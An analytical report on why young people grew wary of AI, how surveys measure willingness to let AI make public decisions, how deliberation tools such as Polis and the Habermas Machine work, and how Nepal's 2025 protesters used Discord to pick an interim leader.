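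### Why young Americans turned against AI

Fear for entry-level jobs is the best-supported explanation. Gallup education researcher Zach Hrynowski said in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that AI's effect on entry-level workers' prospects may be driving the anger, and noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. They are also the most likely to be looking for work. By spring 2026, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years, though AI may not be the cause.

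Young adults became more pessimistic about jobs over the same period that they became more concerned about AI. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. That 12-point rise was the largest of any age group, as was the rise in under-30s' general concern about AI. But people aged 30 to 49 had become just as pessimistic about jobs, at 74%, and were still less likely than under-30s to expect AI to harm society. If jobs are the main reason under-30s are more negative about AI, that must be partly because people without a career have more to lose than people who already have one.

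Most young people who worry about losing a job to AI have not lost one. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reported a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, which the research firm Generation Lab conducted in July and August 2026. It found that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, but only 3% said it had happened to them. Dozens of friends can report the same layoff, so the larger figure is a better measure of how widely such stories spread than of how many jobs have been lost. Fear of losing a job can still change someone's view of AI before they lose one.

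Worry about learning is also widespread, but it explains the recent fall in excitement less well. Gallup found that 80% of young people thought AI designed to complete tasks faster was at least somewhat likely to make learning harder. The wording may have encouraged that answer, since it mentioned speed and difficulty but no possible benefit to learning. In a more neutral question, 42% expected AI to harm their ability to think carefully about information. That figure had not changed significantly since 2025, so it can hardly account for a sharp fall in excitement over the same year. Some of the worry may come from adults. Of the schoolchildren who had talked to their parents about AI, 79% had discussed the risk of relying on it too much.

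Another possibility is that people who grew up with social media learned to distrust the companies behind it and now extend that distrust to AI. Two findings fit this idea. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (August 2026) describes a survey in which young people were suspicious of prominent AI figures and executives. In Gillespie and colleagues' model of trust in AI, confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI and in the laws that govern it was by far the strongest predictor, ahead of AI literacy, expected benefits and perceived risks.

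Neither finding shows that social media caused the distrust. Young people could dislike AI executives because of what those executives say about jobs. Social media also doesn't easily explain the timing, since Americans had been arguing about its harms for years before 2025, and young people's excitement about AI fell mainly afterwards. Old distrust might explain why young people were receptive to bad news about AI, but something more recent must have triggered the change. A survey that asked the same young people about both technologies repeatedly as they aged could test the connection.

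Young Americans may also be unhappy about nearly everything. In the Generation Lab survey, 48% called the economy "poor", 66% disapproved of the president, and the most common answer when asked which party would bring down the cost of living was "neither". Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, called the respondents "thumbs-down on everything" and said that AI was an easy thing to blame. This general unhappiness could account for some of the anger that Gallup measured. It explains less well why young workers came to see AI as less useful, unless unhappy people also judge software more harshly.

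Young people may be avoiding AI at work because they fear how using it will look. Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, reported a Seramount survey of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers. Workers aged 29 and under were far less eager than older colleagues to build AI skills. They were also slightly less likely to use AI in their jobs (58%) than Generation X (67%) or baby boomers (60%). A professor at the Wharton business school told Lin that using AI is riskier for young workers. A manager who knows a senior colleague's abilities may assume AI saves that person time, but suspect that a new recruit can't do the work without it. Young workers' low interest in training might also mean they think they already have the skills.

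Gallup and Pew each repeated their own questions and found young people becoming more negative about AI, so differences between their samples cannot explain the trend. Such differences can explain some of the disagreement between surveys, since Gallup, Pew and Generation Lab covered different age ranges. The surveys also differed in whether they measured anger, concern or expected harm to society.

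### Whether familiarity breeds approval

Defenders of the strong claim might answer that this hostility will pass as people get used to AI, and comparisons between users and non-users seem to support them. In Gallup's survey, daily users were eleven times as likely as non-users to be excited about AI and less than a third as likely to be angry. In South Korea, Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trusting AI and using it.

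But the influence could easily run the other way. People who find AI exciting use it, while people who find it repellent stay away, which would produce the same gap even if using AI changed nobody's opinion. A third factor could also affect both use and opinion. In Greece, 52% of people who were online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. But younger people tend to spend more time online, so this gap may largely reflect age.

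Changes over time are a better test of the idea, and they count against it. Young Americans used AI about as often in 2026 as in 2025, but after another year's experience they liked it less. The fall among daily users is especially informative, because if disappointed people had merely stopped using AI every day, the remaining daily users would have looked more enthusiastic. Some enthusiasts may have cut back while reluctant people started using AI daily because a school or employer expected it, which would lower the average without anyone changing their mind. Gallup would have to follow the same individuals to rule that out.

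Experience might make people more comfortable with AI without making them approve of it. In the Generation Lab survey, 71% of young adults said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. That figure includes people whose comfort hadn't changed, many of whom may have been uneasy in both years. Even a real increase in comfort would be compatible with Gallup's results, just as a warehouse worker can be comfortable with a scanner that records her every movement and still want it removed.

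American adults in their thirties and forties use chatbots about as much as those under 30, yet they are 9 points less likely to expect AI to harm society. The comparison is rough, but how much the two groups use chatbots doesn't explain the difference. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people access to a chatbot, as the Turkish school experiment did for mathematics practice, and measure their trust and approval before and a year later.

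The strongest remaining case for the third premise comes from the youngest members of Gen Z. They were less angry about AI than the oldest members, and a smaller share thought it very likely that AI would make learning harder. They also encountered chatbots at an earlier age, as the theory of a lasting generational difference requires. But they have not yet had to look for a job. If people who were 14 in 2026 are still calmer about AI when they apply for their first full-time jobs, early exposure may have given them a more trusting outlook. If they are by then as angry as today's graduates, they were calmer because of their age.

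## Using AI to make public decisions

Someone may trust a chatbot to explain a rash but not want one to set a hospital's budget. The third premise of the strong claim requires people to trust AI with public decisions such as that budget, and the fourth requires tools that help large groups coordinate. AI can play three roles in a public decision. It can inform people, for instance by explaining how a new bus route would affect their street. It can help them agree by searching thousands of comments for a route that both shopkeepers and cyclists would accept. Or it can make the decision for them by choosing the route itself.

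Young adults are more willing than older adults to let AI make public decisions, although most surveys find that a majority of young adults oppose it. International cooperation would depend more on AI that helps people agree, and there is little evidence on how attitudes toward using AI this way differ by age.

### More demand for help than for decisions

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in governing AI, asked about all three roles in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. Given several ways of making community decisions, 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. Another 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, and 3.7% wanted an AI to do so. While 38% thought people should use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would base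 new policies or rules on the common ground it found.

Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain this reluctance. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should make the decision because humans are the ones it affects.

The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample is more urban and more comfortable online than the world's population. The project didn't publish the answers by age, but 67% of participants were under 35. Even if everyone who wanted an AI to decide was under 35, that would be only about 6% of the participants in that age group. By the same calculation, at most about a fifth of participants under 35 wanted to base new rules on common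 ground found by AI.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that before the American elections of November 2026, 21% of voters under 35 planned to seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. This ratio, a little under three to one, is about the same as the ratio for using chatbots at all in Pew's survey earlier that year. Young people therefore don't seem especially keen to ask chatbots about politics, given how many of them already use chatbots. Far more voters under 35, 69%, planned to rely on social media.

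The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers government use of AI across OECD countries. People rated their confidence that agencies using AI would achieve six things, including cheaper services, fair treatment and human control of critical decisions. Among people aged 50 and over, 41% were not confident about any of the six, compared with 24% of those aged 18 to 29. But the share who were confident about at least five hardly varied with age, and was 22% overall. Young people were therefore less sceptical of government AI, but not more enthusiastic about it. This doesn't seem to be because they trust government more, since older people trusted their national governments slightly more.

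### Whether the young would let AI decide

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about AI in politics several times since 2019, asking a different question each time. In the first survey, one in four people said they would rather have AI than politicians make important decisions about running their country, according to the university's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. TechCentral reported that the results were consistent across age groups.

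Two years later, IE University's researchers asked how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, including more than 60% of those aged 25 to 34 and 56% of those aged 35 to 44. Most people over 55 were against. According to NBC Washington, the sample was 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the United States and China.

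The question described an algorithm that would work for the respondent's benefit, without specifying how many seats it would get. Someone who would give software a few seats as an experiment therefore counted the same as someone who wanted to abolish parliament. IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, described both as wanting the more drastic change. The published answers for and against add up to 100%, with no share reported for people who were unsure.

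IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked people about an app that uses data on a person's political opinions to suggest candidates. It gives the percentage of each age group who said yes to the question, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?"

| Age | Would trust the app to vote for them (%) |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 34.8 |
| 25–34 | 34.0 |
| 35–44 | 28.5 |
| 45–54 | 17.7 |
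| 55–64 | 12.6 |
| 65 and over | 8.8 |

This is a large age gap, but nearly two-thirds of the youngest group said no. The gap between countries was just as wide, from 7% in the United Kingdom to 33% in Poland. In 2025, the researchers asked about bosses rather than politicians. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% of respondents would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI, and that answers were similar at every age. Because the questions kept changing, these surveys can't show whether people become less willing to hand decisions to AI as they get older.

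An American poll from late 2025 found more support for AI rule. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to the questionnaire in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), pollsters first told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials and politicians. They then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, respondents would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 41% supported the idea and 49% opposed it.

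The question presented AI as the remedy for a problem named in the introduction, which probably raised support. On another question, 35% supported putting AI in charge of the world's largest militaries, with the stated aim of reducing war deaths. Support was 40% among voters aged 18 to 24 and 30% among those aged 35 to 39. The poll included nobody over 39, so it can't show how much young voters differ from their parents. AI control of policy had the support of 55% of conservatives, a higher share than among young voters as a whole, according to Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025).

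Other American surveys used plainer questions and found more resistance. In a Pew survey reported in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60% of adults opposed AI having any role in decisions about how to govern the country. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions and 32% trusted it to make unbiased ones. Both surveys included older adults, so question wording can't explain all of the difference from the Rasmussen poll.

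The ninth Global Dialogue shows the effect of the question more clearly, because the same people answered both versions. While 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Those who agreed that AI could do better than politicians may have been expressing little more than a low opinion of politicians. When people could also choose to decide for themselves with AI's help, they overwhelmingly preferred that to handing over the decision. The project has also published quite different figures for similar questions. Agnew, its research director, reported that 37% favored AI over government representatives, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% favored AI over local representatives.

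Support also depends on human supervision. In IE University's 2024 survey, 58.6% of Europeans were comfortable with AI deciding who gets welfare benefits and how much, but only 12.4% would let it do so without a human checking. 64% opposed any use of AI in parole decisions.

These surveys show that younger people are more open to AI making public decisions, but this only weakly supports the third premise, because a voter who would replace parliament with an algorithm may have given up on deciding things together. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute gave roughly that explanation for his poll, arguing that young people were so disillusioned with institutions that they would hand control to AI.

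### How Polis finds agreement between opposing groups

Polis, a free website that a small team of programmers started in 2012, is the best-known tool for finding agreement in a large crowd. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues described how it works in *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (2021). Organisers choose a topic and supply the first few short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to anyone, so there are no threads to argue in.

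The software then groups people who vote alike. It records the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map on which people with similar votes are close together. A standard clustering method divides the map into two to five groups. The software has no data on anyone's age or party, so the groups depend only on votes.

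Polis then scores each statement by how much agreement it wins in every group. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

(number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only a few votes from looking certain to win or lose. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score, so a statement that one group rejects gets a low score even if every other group strongly supports it.

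Suppose 12 people vote on what their city should do about rental scooters. Eight of them (group A) mostly dislike scooters and four (group B) mostly ride them.

| Statement | Group A agreeing | Group B agreeing | Everyone agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban scooters from the centre | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.15 |
| Let riders park anywhere | 0 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.08 |
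| Fine riders who block pavements | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 |

The ban and the fine each win eight votes out of 12, so an ordinary vote would treat them as equal. Polis ranks the fine far higher because most people in both groups support it. Researchers call this approach "bridging". The social network X uses a version of it for Community Notes, which appear under misleading posts only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

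In practice, Polis participants leave many statements without a vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop on AI and democracy that ended with 57 participants using Polis to poll themselves. They cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements, about 62% of the possible total. The statement they rejected most was a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents.

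Bridging can't create agreement that isn't there. If the two groups in the scooter example agreed on nothing, the highest score would go to a platitude about safe streets. Even their agreement on a fine doesn't settle how much riders should pay or who should catch them. Polis also relies little on recent AI, since grouping people by their votes requires only decades-old statistical methods.

### The Habermas Machine

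Polis searches for agreement among statements that people have already written. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses a language model to write new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups, typically of five people, in these steps:

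1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings by comparing the drafts in pairs, and the best-placed drafts go to the group, whose members rank them for themselves.
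5. Each person criticises the winning statement. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revisions, and the prediction and ranking steps run again.

Under this rule, a draft ranks first if three of the five people are predicted to prefer it to every alternative, even if the other two hate it. The criticism round gives those two another chance to change the statement. Polis instead protects minorities by giving a low score to any statement that one of its groups rejects.

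More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one comparison, the researchers paid some participants to act as mediators and write statements for their groups. The groups preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups was about 8 percentage points higher after the process. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

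The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. The experiment also used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than those of 2026. A newer model would probably write better statements, but better writing would not remove the other limits. The machine did not check facts or keep people on topic, and participants never spoke to each other. The result also had no consequences for them, which makes it easier to accept a compromise on the voting age.

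DeepMind later published code for the machine so that other researchers could run it. Other groups have tried AI in smaller parts of a discussion. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026), in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, tested an assistant that helped people improve their proposals after others asked for clarification. Most participants approved of the changes, which made their ideas more specific and easier to measure. A third remained sceptical but endorsed the organisers' use of AI for revisions.

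Researchers have also combined AI summaries with voting by larger crowds. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, more than 1,500 people helped produce policy guidelines in two weeks for around $10,000. The guidelines won 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% to 75% in every group, whether people were grouped by age, religion, party or other characteristics. This is direct evidence that people of different ages can agree through such a process, and nothing in the results suggests that the process depends on young people.

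### Taiwan's consultations

Taiwan has used these methods in government for longer than almost anywhere else. In spring 2014, students occupied its parliament to protest a trade agreement with China. Later that year, a government minister asked civic-minded programmers for a way to consult the public online, and they created vTaiwan. It used Polis for the early stages of a consultation. Audrey Tang, who now says Generation Alpha is naturally good at collaborating, helped build vTaiwan.

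In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Polis showed that participants had split into one group for Uber and one against it. As people wrote new statements to attract wider support, both groups came to agree on matters such as insurance and proper registration. Officials then questioned Uber and taxi representatives in a public meeting, and the government drew on the points of agreement in new rules for taxis booked by app. Horton (2018) reported in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (MIT Technology Review) that the platform had handled 26 issues by then and that about 80% had led to some government action.

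"Some government action" is a loose standard, and the government might have taken some of those actions anyway. vTaiwan also became less active after its first years. Taiwan moved on to other methods, including a 2024 online assembly on fraudulent advertisements that use AI-made images of famous people. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and organisers picked about 450 volunteers who, as a group, reflected the population. They met by video in groups of about ten, using software to manage the discussion and AI to help summarise it. Later that year parliament passed a law that made online platforms take more responsibility for fraudulent advertisements, as participants had wanted.

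### Team Mirai in Japan

The Japanese party Team Mirai ("Team Future") is trying to bring AI into politics by winning elections. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, is an AI engineer and science-fiction writer. When he ran unsuccessfully for governor of Tokyo in 2024, a computer-generated likeness of him answered voters' questions online, and anyone could propose changes to his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. He founded the party in 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that summer.

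Japan's Team Mirai won 11 seats in the 2026 lower-house election, according to *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, a HuffPost Korea interview with party leader Takahiro Anno (조, 2026). The interview describes the party as using AI and programming to reflect citizens' opinions in real time. In practice, the party uses AI to sort large numbers of public comments into themes, help find agreement, and explain bills in plain language, while its politicians decide how to vote.

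The party has 11 of the 465 seats, a little over 2%, so it can't pass a law without support from other parties. Its success is also poor evidence of voters' attitudes toward AI, because people who vote for a new party may like its tax policy or be tired of the old parties. In News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*, Anno predicts that AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and will reshape government and policymaking.

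### The ages of builders and participants

None of these tools came from people who grew up with AI. Tang was born in 1981 and was 33 when vTaiwan began. Anno was 35 in 2026 and had been an adult for more than a decade when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Polis is older than many members of Generation Alpha. Tang and Anno did grow up with computers, which fits the digital-native idea, but two gifted programmers are weak evidence about the millions of other people born in the same years. Anyone who can read a sentence and press a button can use their tools.

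Participants come from a wide range of ages too. Taiwan has a separate official website, Join, where the responsible ministry must answer any petition that gathers 5,000 signatures. A 16-year-old used it in 2017 to call for limits on disposable plastic tableware, and the government later restricted plastic straws. Yet Tang has said that the site's most active users include both teenagers and people around retirement age, and suggested that these groups have more free time than people in between. That would be an age effect, and today's teenagers may well become less active when they have jobs and children.

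*Gen(Z)AI* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes Canadian forums where people aged 17 to 23, helped by experts, discussed how to govern AI. The organisers concluded that ordinary people can show extraordinary collective judgement when they have good information and time to deliberate. Advocates of citizens' assemblies make the same argument about adults of every age. The project did not give older people the same task, so it does not show that young people are better at it.

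### Who takes part, and who can cheat

Critics object that volunteers in an online consultation don't represent the public. Bridging helps when one side is outnumbered, because the score doesn't depend on group size, but it can't help when a group is missing. If the four scooter riders in the example had never heard about the consultation, the ban would score 0.90 and easily beat the fine. Random invitations, as in Taiwan's 2024 assembly, make such gaps less likely, and organisers can select volunteers to match the population by age and region. But they can only choose among people who accept, and those people probably care more about politics than people who ignore the invitation.

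A second worry is manipulation, because anyone can use AI to write thousands of statements or operate thousands of fake accounts. Polis is somewhat resistant to the simplest version of this attack. If opponents of scooters added 96 fake accounts that voted exactly like group A, support for the ban would rise from 67% to 96% of all votes, but the ban's score would rise only from 0.15 to about 0.17, because group B would still reject it.

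In a consultation with many statements, a cleverer attacker could defeat this protection by making fake accounts vote like scooter riders on everything except the ban. Polis would then put the accounts in group B, and 12 of them would be enough to raise the ban's score to 0.65, well above the fine's. Organisers therefore have to check that each account belongs to a real person, for example by verifying phone numbers, but these checks discourage some honest participants.

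The people who run the AI could also influence the result, since a language model that drafts or summarises opinions can favour one side through its choice of words. Publishing the original comments lets outsiders check a summary against them, and the Habermas Machine lets participants criticise a draft and vote on it. These safeguards work only if people use them, and a busy participant may approve a fluent paragraph that slightly misstates what they wrote. Many people are also wary of the companies involved. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, trust was high for chatbots but not for the companies that made them. A government could run such a tool on open software instead, but in the OECD's survey only 34% of respondents were confident that government agencies would be transparent about how they use AI.

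### Weak links to binding decisions

Most of these consultations are only advisory. A ministry can disregard the results, and the public seems to expect this. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt proposals from a public consultation. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. Better software can't fix that, and a consultation that officials ignore may leave people more cynical.

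Defenders reply that advice can carry weight if the government promises in advance to respond to it, as Taiwan does with petitions that reach 5,000 signatures. They can also argue that elected politicians should make the final decision, because voters can remove them but not an algorithm or a few hundred volunteers. The public appears to agree, since few people in the Global Dialogue wanted new rules to be based on common ground found by AI. Team Mirai avoids part of the problem because its members can take what they learn from citizens into parliament and vote on it.

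There is usually no parliament to take up the results of a consultation held across several countries. The Global Dialogues gather opinions from dozens of countries, which AI translation has made cheaper, but no government has to act on the answers. When young Nepalis used Discord to choose a candidate for interim prime minister in 2025, the post was in a single country that already had a president and an army. A dozen governments might use Polis to find a fishing quota that crews in every country would accept, but each government would still have to pass the quota into law, inspect its own boats and trust that the other eleven were doing the same.

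## Online youth movements and the protests of 2025

The fourth premise of the strong claim requires young people to coordinate in new ways and across borders. Its strongest example is Nepal, where in September 2025 young protesters brought down a government and then used the chat platform Discord to pick a candidate to lead the next one. Protesters in other countries copied some of their methods. But the vote on Discord concerned only Nepal, AI played a small part in it, and the government that Nepalis elected six months later has relied heavily on decrees.

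### How Nepal's government fell

Nepal had 27 prime ministers between 1990 and September 2025, according to *From Streets to Discord* (Mulmi, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Three parties had taken turns in office since 2015. Their leaders' average age was 70, while 56% of the population was under 30. In the weeks before the protests, young Nepalis were sharing videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with those of ordinary people.

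On 28 August the government, citing a Supreme Court order, gave social media companies seven days to register. When the deadline passed on 4 September, the government banned 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Many families lost their usual way of talking to relatives working abroad, whose earnings make up about a quarter of Nepal's economy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports that downloads of one program for getting around internet blocks rose by 8,000% within days. Mulmi lists Discord among the banned platforms, but Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* reports that it escaped the ban. Organisers used Discord to plan a march on parliament for 8 September.

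Thousands of people came, many in school uniform. Some threw bricks and stormed the parliament grounds, and security forces opened fire, killing 19 protesters that day, most of them under 30. The next day, crowds of all ages burned parliament, the Supreme Court, several ministries and the homes of leading politicians. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September, and the army imposed a curfew. OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025) quotes a police spokesman who put the death toll at more than 70, and Mulmi gives 74.

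Online organising brought the crowd to parliament, but Oli did not resign until after the killings and a day of arson that the organisers had not planned and could not stop. The discussion on Discord about who should govern began only after he had left office.

### How the Discord vote worked

The army chief asked the protesters for a representative to negotiate with, and they had none. Chowdhury (2025), in *Leaderless and Logged In*, reports that Hami Nepal stepped in. This charity, which grew out of relief work after the 2015 earthquake, ran the Discord server Youths Against Corruption. Its volunteers asked users whom to consider, contacted some of those named and narrowed the list through a series of polls, according to Brown Political Review's *A Discord-Led Democracy*. Anyone could raise a digital hand to speak in a voice call that lasted about seven hours, while polls ran alongside.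 Volunteers moderated the discussion, and rumours were checked in a separate room.

On the evening of 10 September 2025, 7,586 people on a Discord server voted on who should lead an interim government in Nepal. Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice known for opposing corruption, won with 50%, or roughly 3,800 votes in a country of nearly 30 million people. The server had 154,300 members, according to *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026), so about 5% of them voted.

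Other accounts give different numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Global Gen Z Protests Have Shocked and Transformed Governments* reports more than 10,000 voters. A participant told Chowdhury that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening. The numbers differ partly because the server was growing quickly and held more than one poll. In another poll, 89% of nearly 7,000 voters supported a formal petition for Karki to become prime minister. That poll is better evidence that she was widely acceptable, since a candidate can win 50% of a vote while the other half detests her. Polis, a tool for finding agreement between opposing groups, would have tested this directly.

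Nobody could check who the voters were. They used pseudonyms, and foreigners and Nepalis living abroad had joined the server. Gupta writes in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* that hackers interfered with several of the polls. One participant told Chowdhury that invitations passed from person to person, which would have excluded people who didn't know a member. The same participant thought the debate was more authentic because the established parties' youth wings were still on Facebook.

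### What ChatGPT contributed

The Times of London reported, under the headline *Nepali protesters use ChatGPT to pick their new leader*, that users of the forum asked ChatGPT for possible candidates. The Morning Telegraph, relaying the story, said that ChatGPT suggested an Oxford-educated engineer and a former education minister, as well as Karki and Balendra Shah, a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu, and weighed their strengths and weaknesses.

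People debated the candidates for hours and then voted, but Charter 97 (2025), a Belarusian news site, exaggerated the story by telling readers that an artificial intelligence had chosen Karki for the role. Shah was the first name that users raised, according to Gyawali, and Karki was already a national figure, so the protesters had little need for software to find either of them. To judge whether ChatGPT influenced the result, we would need to know how many voters saw its comparison and whether it changed their minds.

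Organisers also used AI before the march. Ayush Basyal, a 26-year-old student, told Nieman Reports that his team had tried out memes on the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might work as slogans. This was useful for publicity, but it doesn't amount to a new way of making decisions.

### Who really chose Karki

President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed Karki prime minister on 12 September. Nepal's constitution requires the prime minister to come from the House of Representatives, and Mulmi notes that it also bars former chief justices. Poudel relied on the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that an emergency can justify an act the law would otherwise forbid. He then dissolved parliament.

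Gupta considers the appointment unconstitutional and thinks it sets a dangerous precedent, because future leaders could claim that a crowd and an online poll entitle them to ignore legal limits. Mulmi has more sympathy for President Poudel. Government buildings were in ruins, monarchists were trying to join the negotiations, and Poudel's resignation might have left no recognised authority.

It is also unclear how much the poll decided. Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, told Chowdhury that a core group of organisers had probably settled on a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". Reason describes the event as a rushed chat about whom to suggest to the army. Karki's win is some evidence against Garimella's theory, since a participant said that Hami Nepal's members favoured Shah. But Shah did not want the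 interim post and publicly supported Karki, so the organisers could have changed their preference before the vote.

The poll gave the army and the president a name that many protesters would accept when nobody could speak for the protesters as a group. That was valuable and may have prevented more violence. But the participants had no power to install Karki, and because the generals found her acceptable, we don't know what would have happened if participants had chosen someone the generals opposed.

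### From the server to the cabinet

Karki's government held an election on 5 March 2026, as promised. *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (Prakash, 2026) reports that more than 800,000 people had joined the electoral roll, over two-thirds of them from Gen Z. Shah stood for the Rastriya Swatantra Party, a young party that had come fourth in 2022. He challenged Oli in a constituency that Oli had won six times since 1991 and beat him by almost 50,000 votes. The party took nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Representatives.

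Gyawali, a 23-year-old Nepali student, describes young people making videos to persuade their parents and grandparents to vote for Shah's party. When a teenager too young to vote asked on Reddit how to change their parents' minds, someone suggested opening the parents' Facebook accounts, blocking the politicians they liked and following Shah instead. The advice shows that people can use their skill with social media to manipulate voters as easily as to reason with them.

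Shah became prime minister on 27 March at the age of 35 (Rana, 2026, *A generational change in Nepali politics*). He is a millennial, like Sudan Gurung, the 36-year-old head of Hami Nepal. Gen Z made up much of the crowd and cast many of the votes, but the people who gained most from the uprising were older.

The new government detained Oli and his former home minister the day after Shah took office. An official inquiry into the September violence had recommended investigating political leaders and security officials, so the arrests had some basis beyond revenge. Nepali Times' *100 Days of Balenism* found opinion split between supporters who thought Shah could do no wrong and critics who considered his many decrees erratic and authoritarian.

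Shah has 4.7 million Facebook followers but seldom explains his decisions, according to *Inside the strange, disciplined, unreachable world of Nepal’s Prime Minister* (Mahara, Pokharel and Giri, 2026). In May he walked out of a joint session of parliament 45 minutes into the president's speech presenting the Shah government's programme. The Kathmandu Post's editorial *Nepali PM Balendra Shah’s patchy 100 days in office* (2026) accused the government of choosing "quick delivery at any cost" over due process. The government says it is moving fast to reform the state, according to the newspaper's *Four and a half months on, Shah government faces questions over governance* (2026).

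By mid-November Shah's government had issued 13 ordinances and sent the president two more, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026). An ordinance is a decree with the force of law, meant for urgent matters while parliament is not sitting. Shah's party has the votes to pass bills, so his need for so many ordinances is harder to explain than it would be for a government without a majority.

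Eight months is too short a time to judge whether Shah will reduce corruption or create jobs, but long enough to see that he has so far concentrated decisions in his own office. The young voters who supported him may be satisfied with that, since many of them wanted results from government more than a share in running it. But under the strong claim, decision-making should become more cooperative, and Shah's record so far is evidence against that.

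### What spread between countries

The protests in Nepal, Madagascar and Indonesia, which prompted Patience's essay on Gen Z and world order, influenced each other. Indonesian protesters flew the pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece*, whose heroes fight oppressive rulers. The flag, a grinning skull in a straw hat, reached Nepal in early September and later appeared in Madagascar, Peru and Mexico. The videos about politicians' children also came from abroad, although Nieman Reports traces them to the Philippines and Gyawali to Indonesia.

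Activists from other countries joined Nepal's Discord servers and told Nieman Reports that they had picked up ideas there. Morocco's protesters organised through a Discord channel that grew to more than 250,000 members. Some of the organisers considered Discord safer than other platforms because the police did not know it well. Emigrants also took part in their home countries' politics from abroad, as Nepalis did in the debate over Karki.

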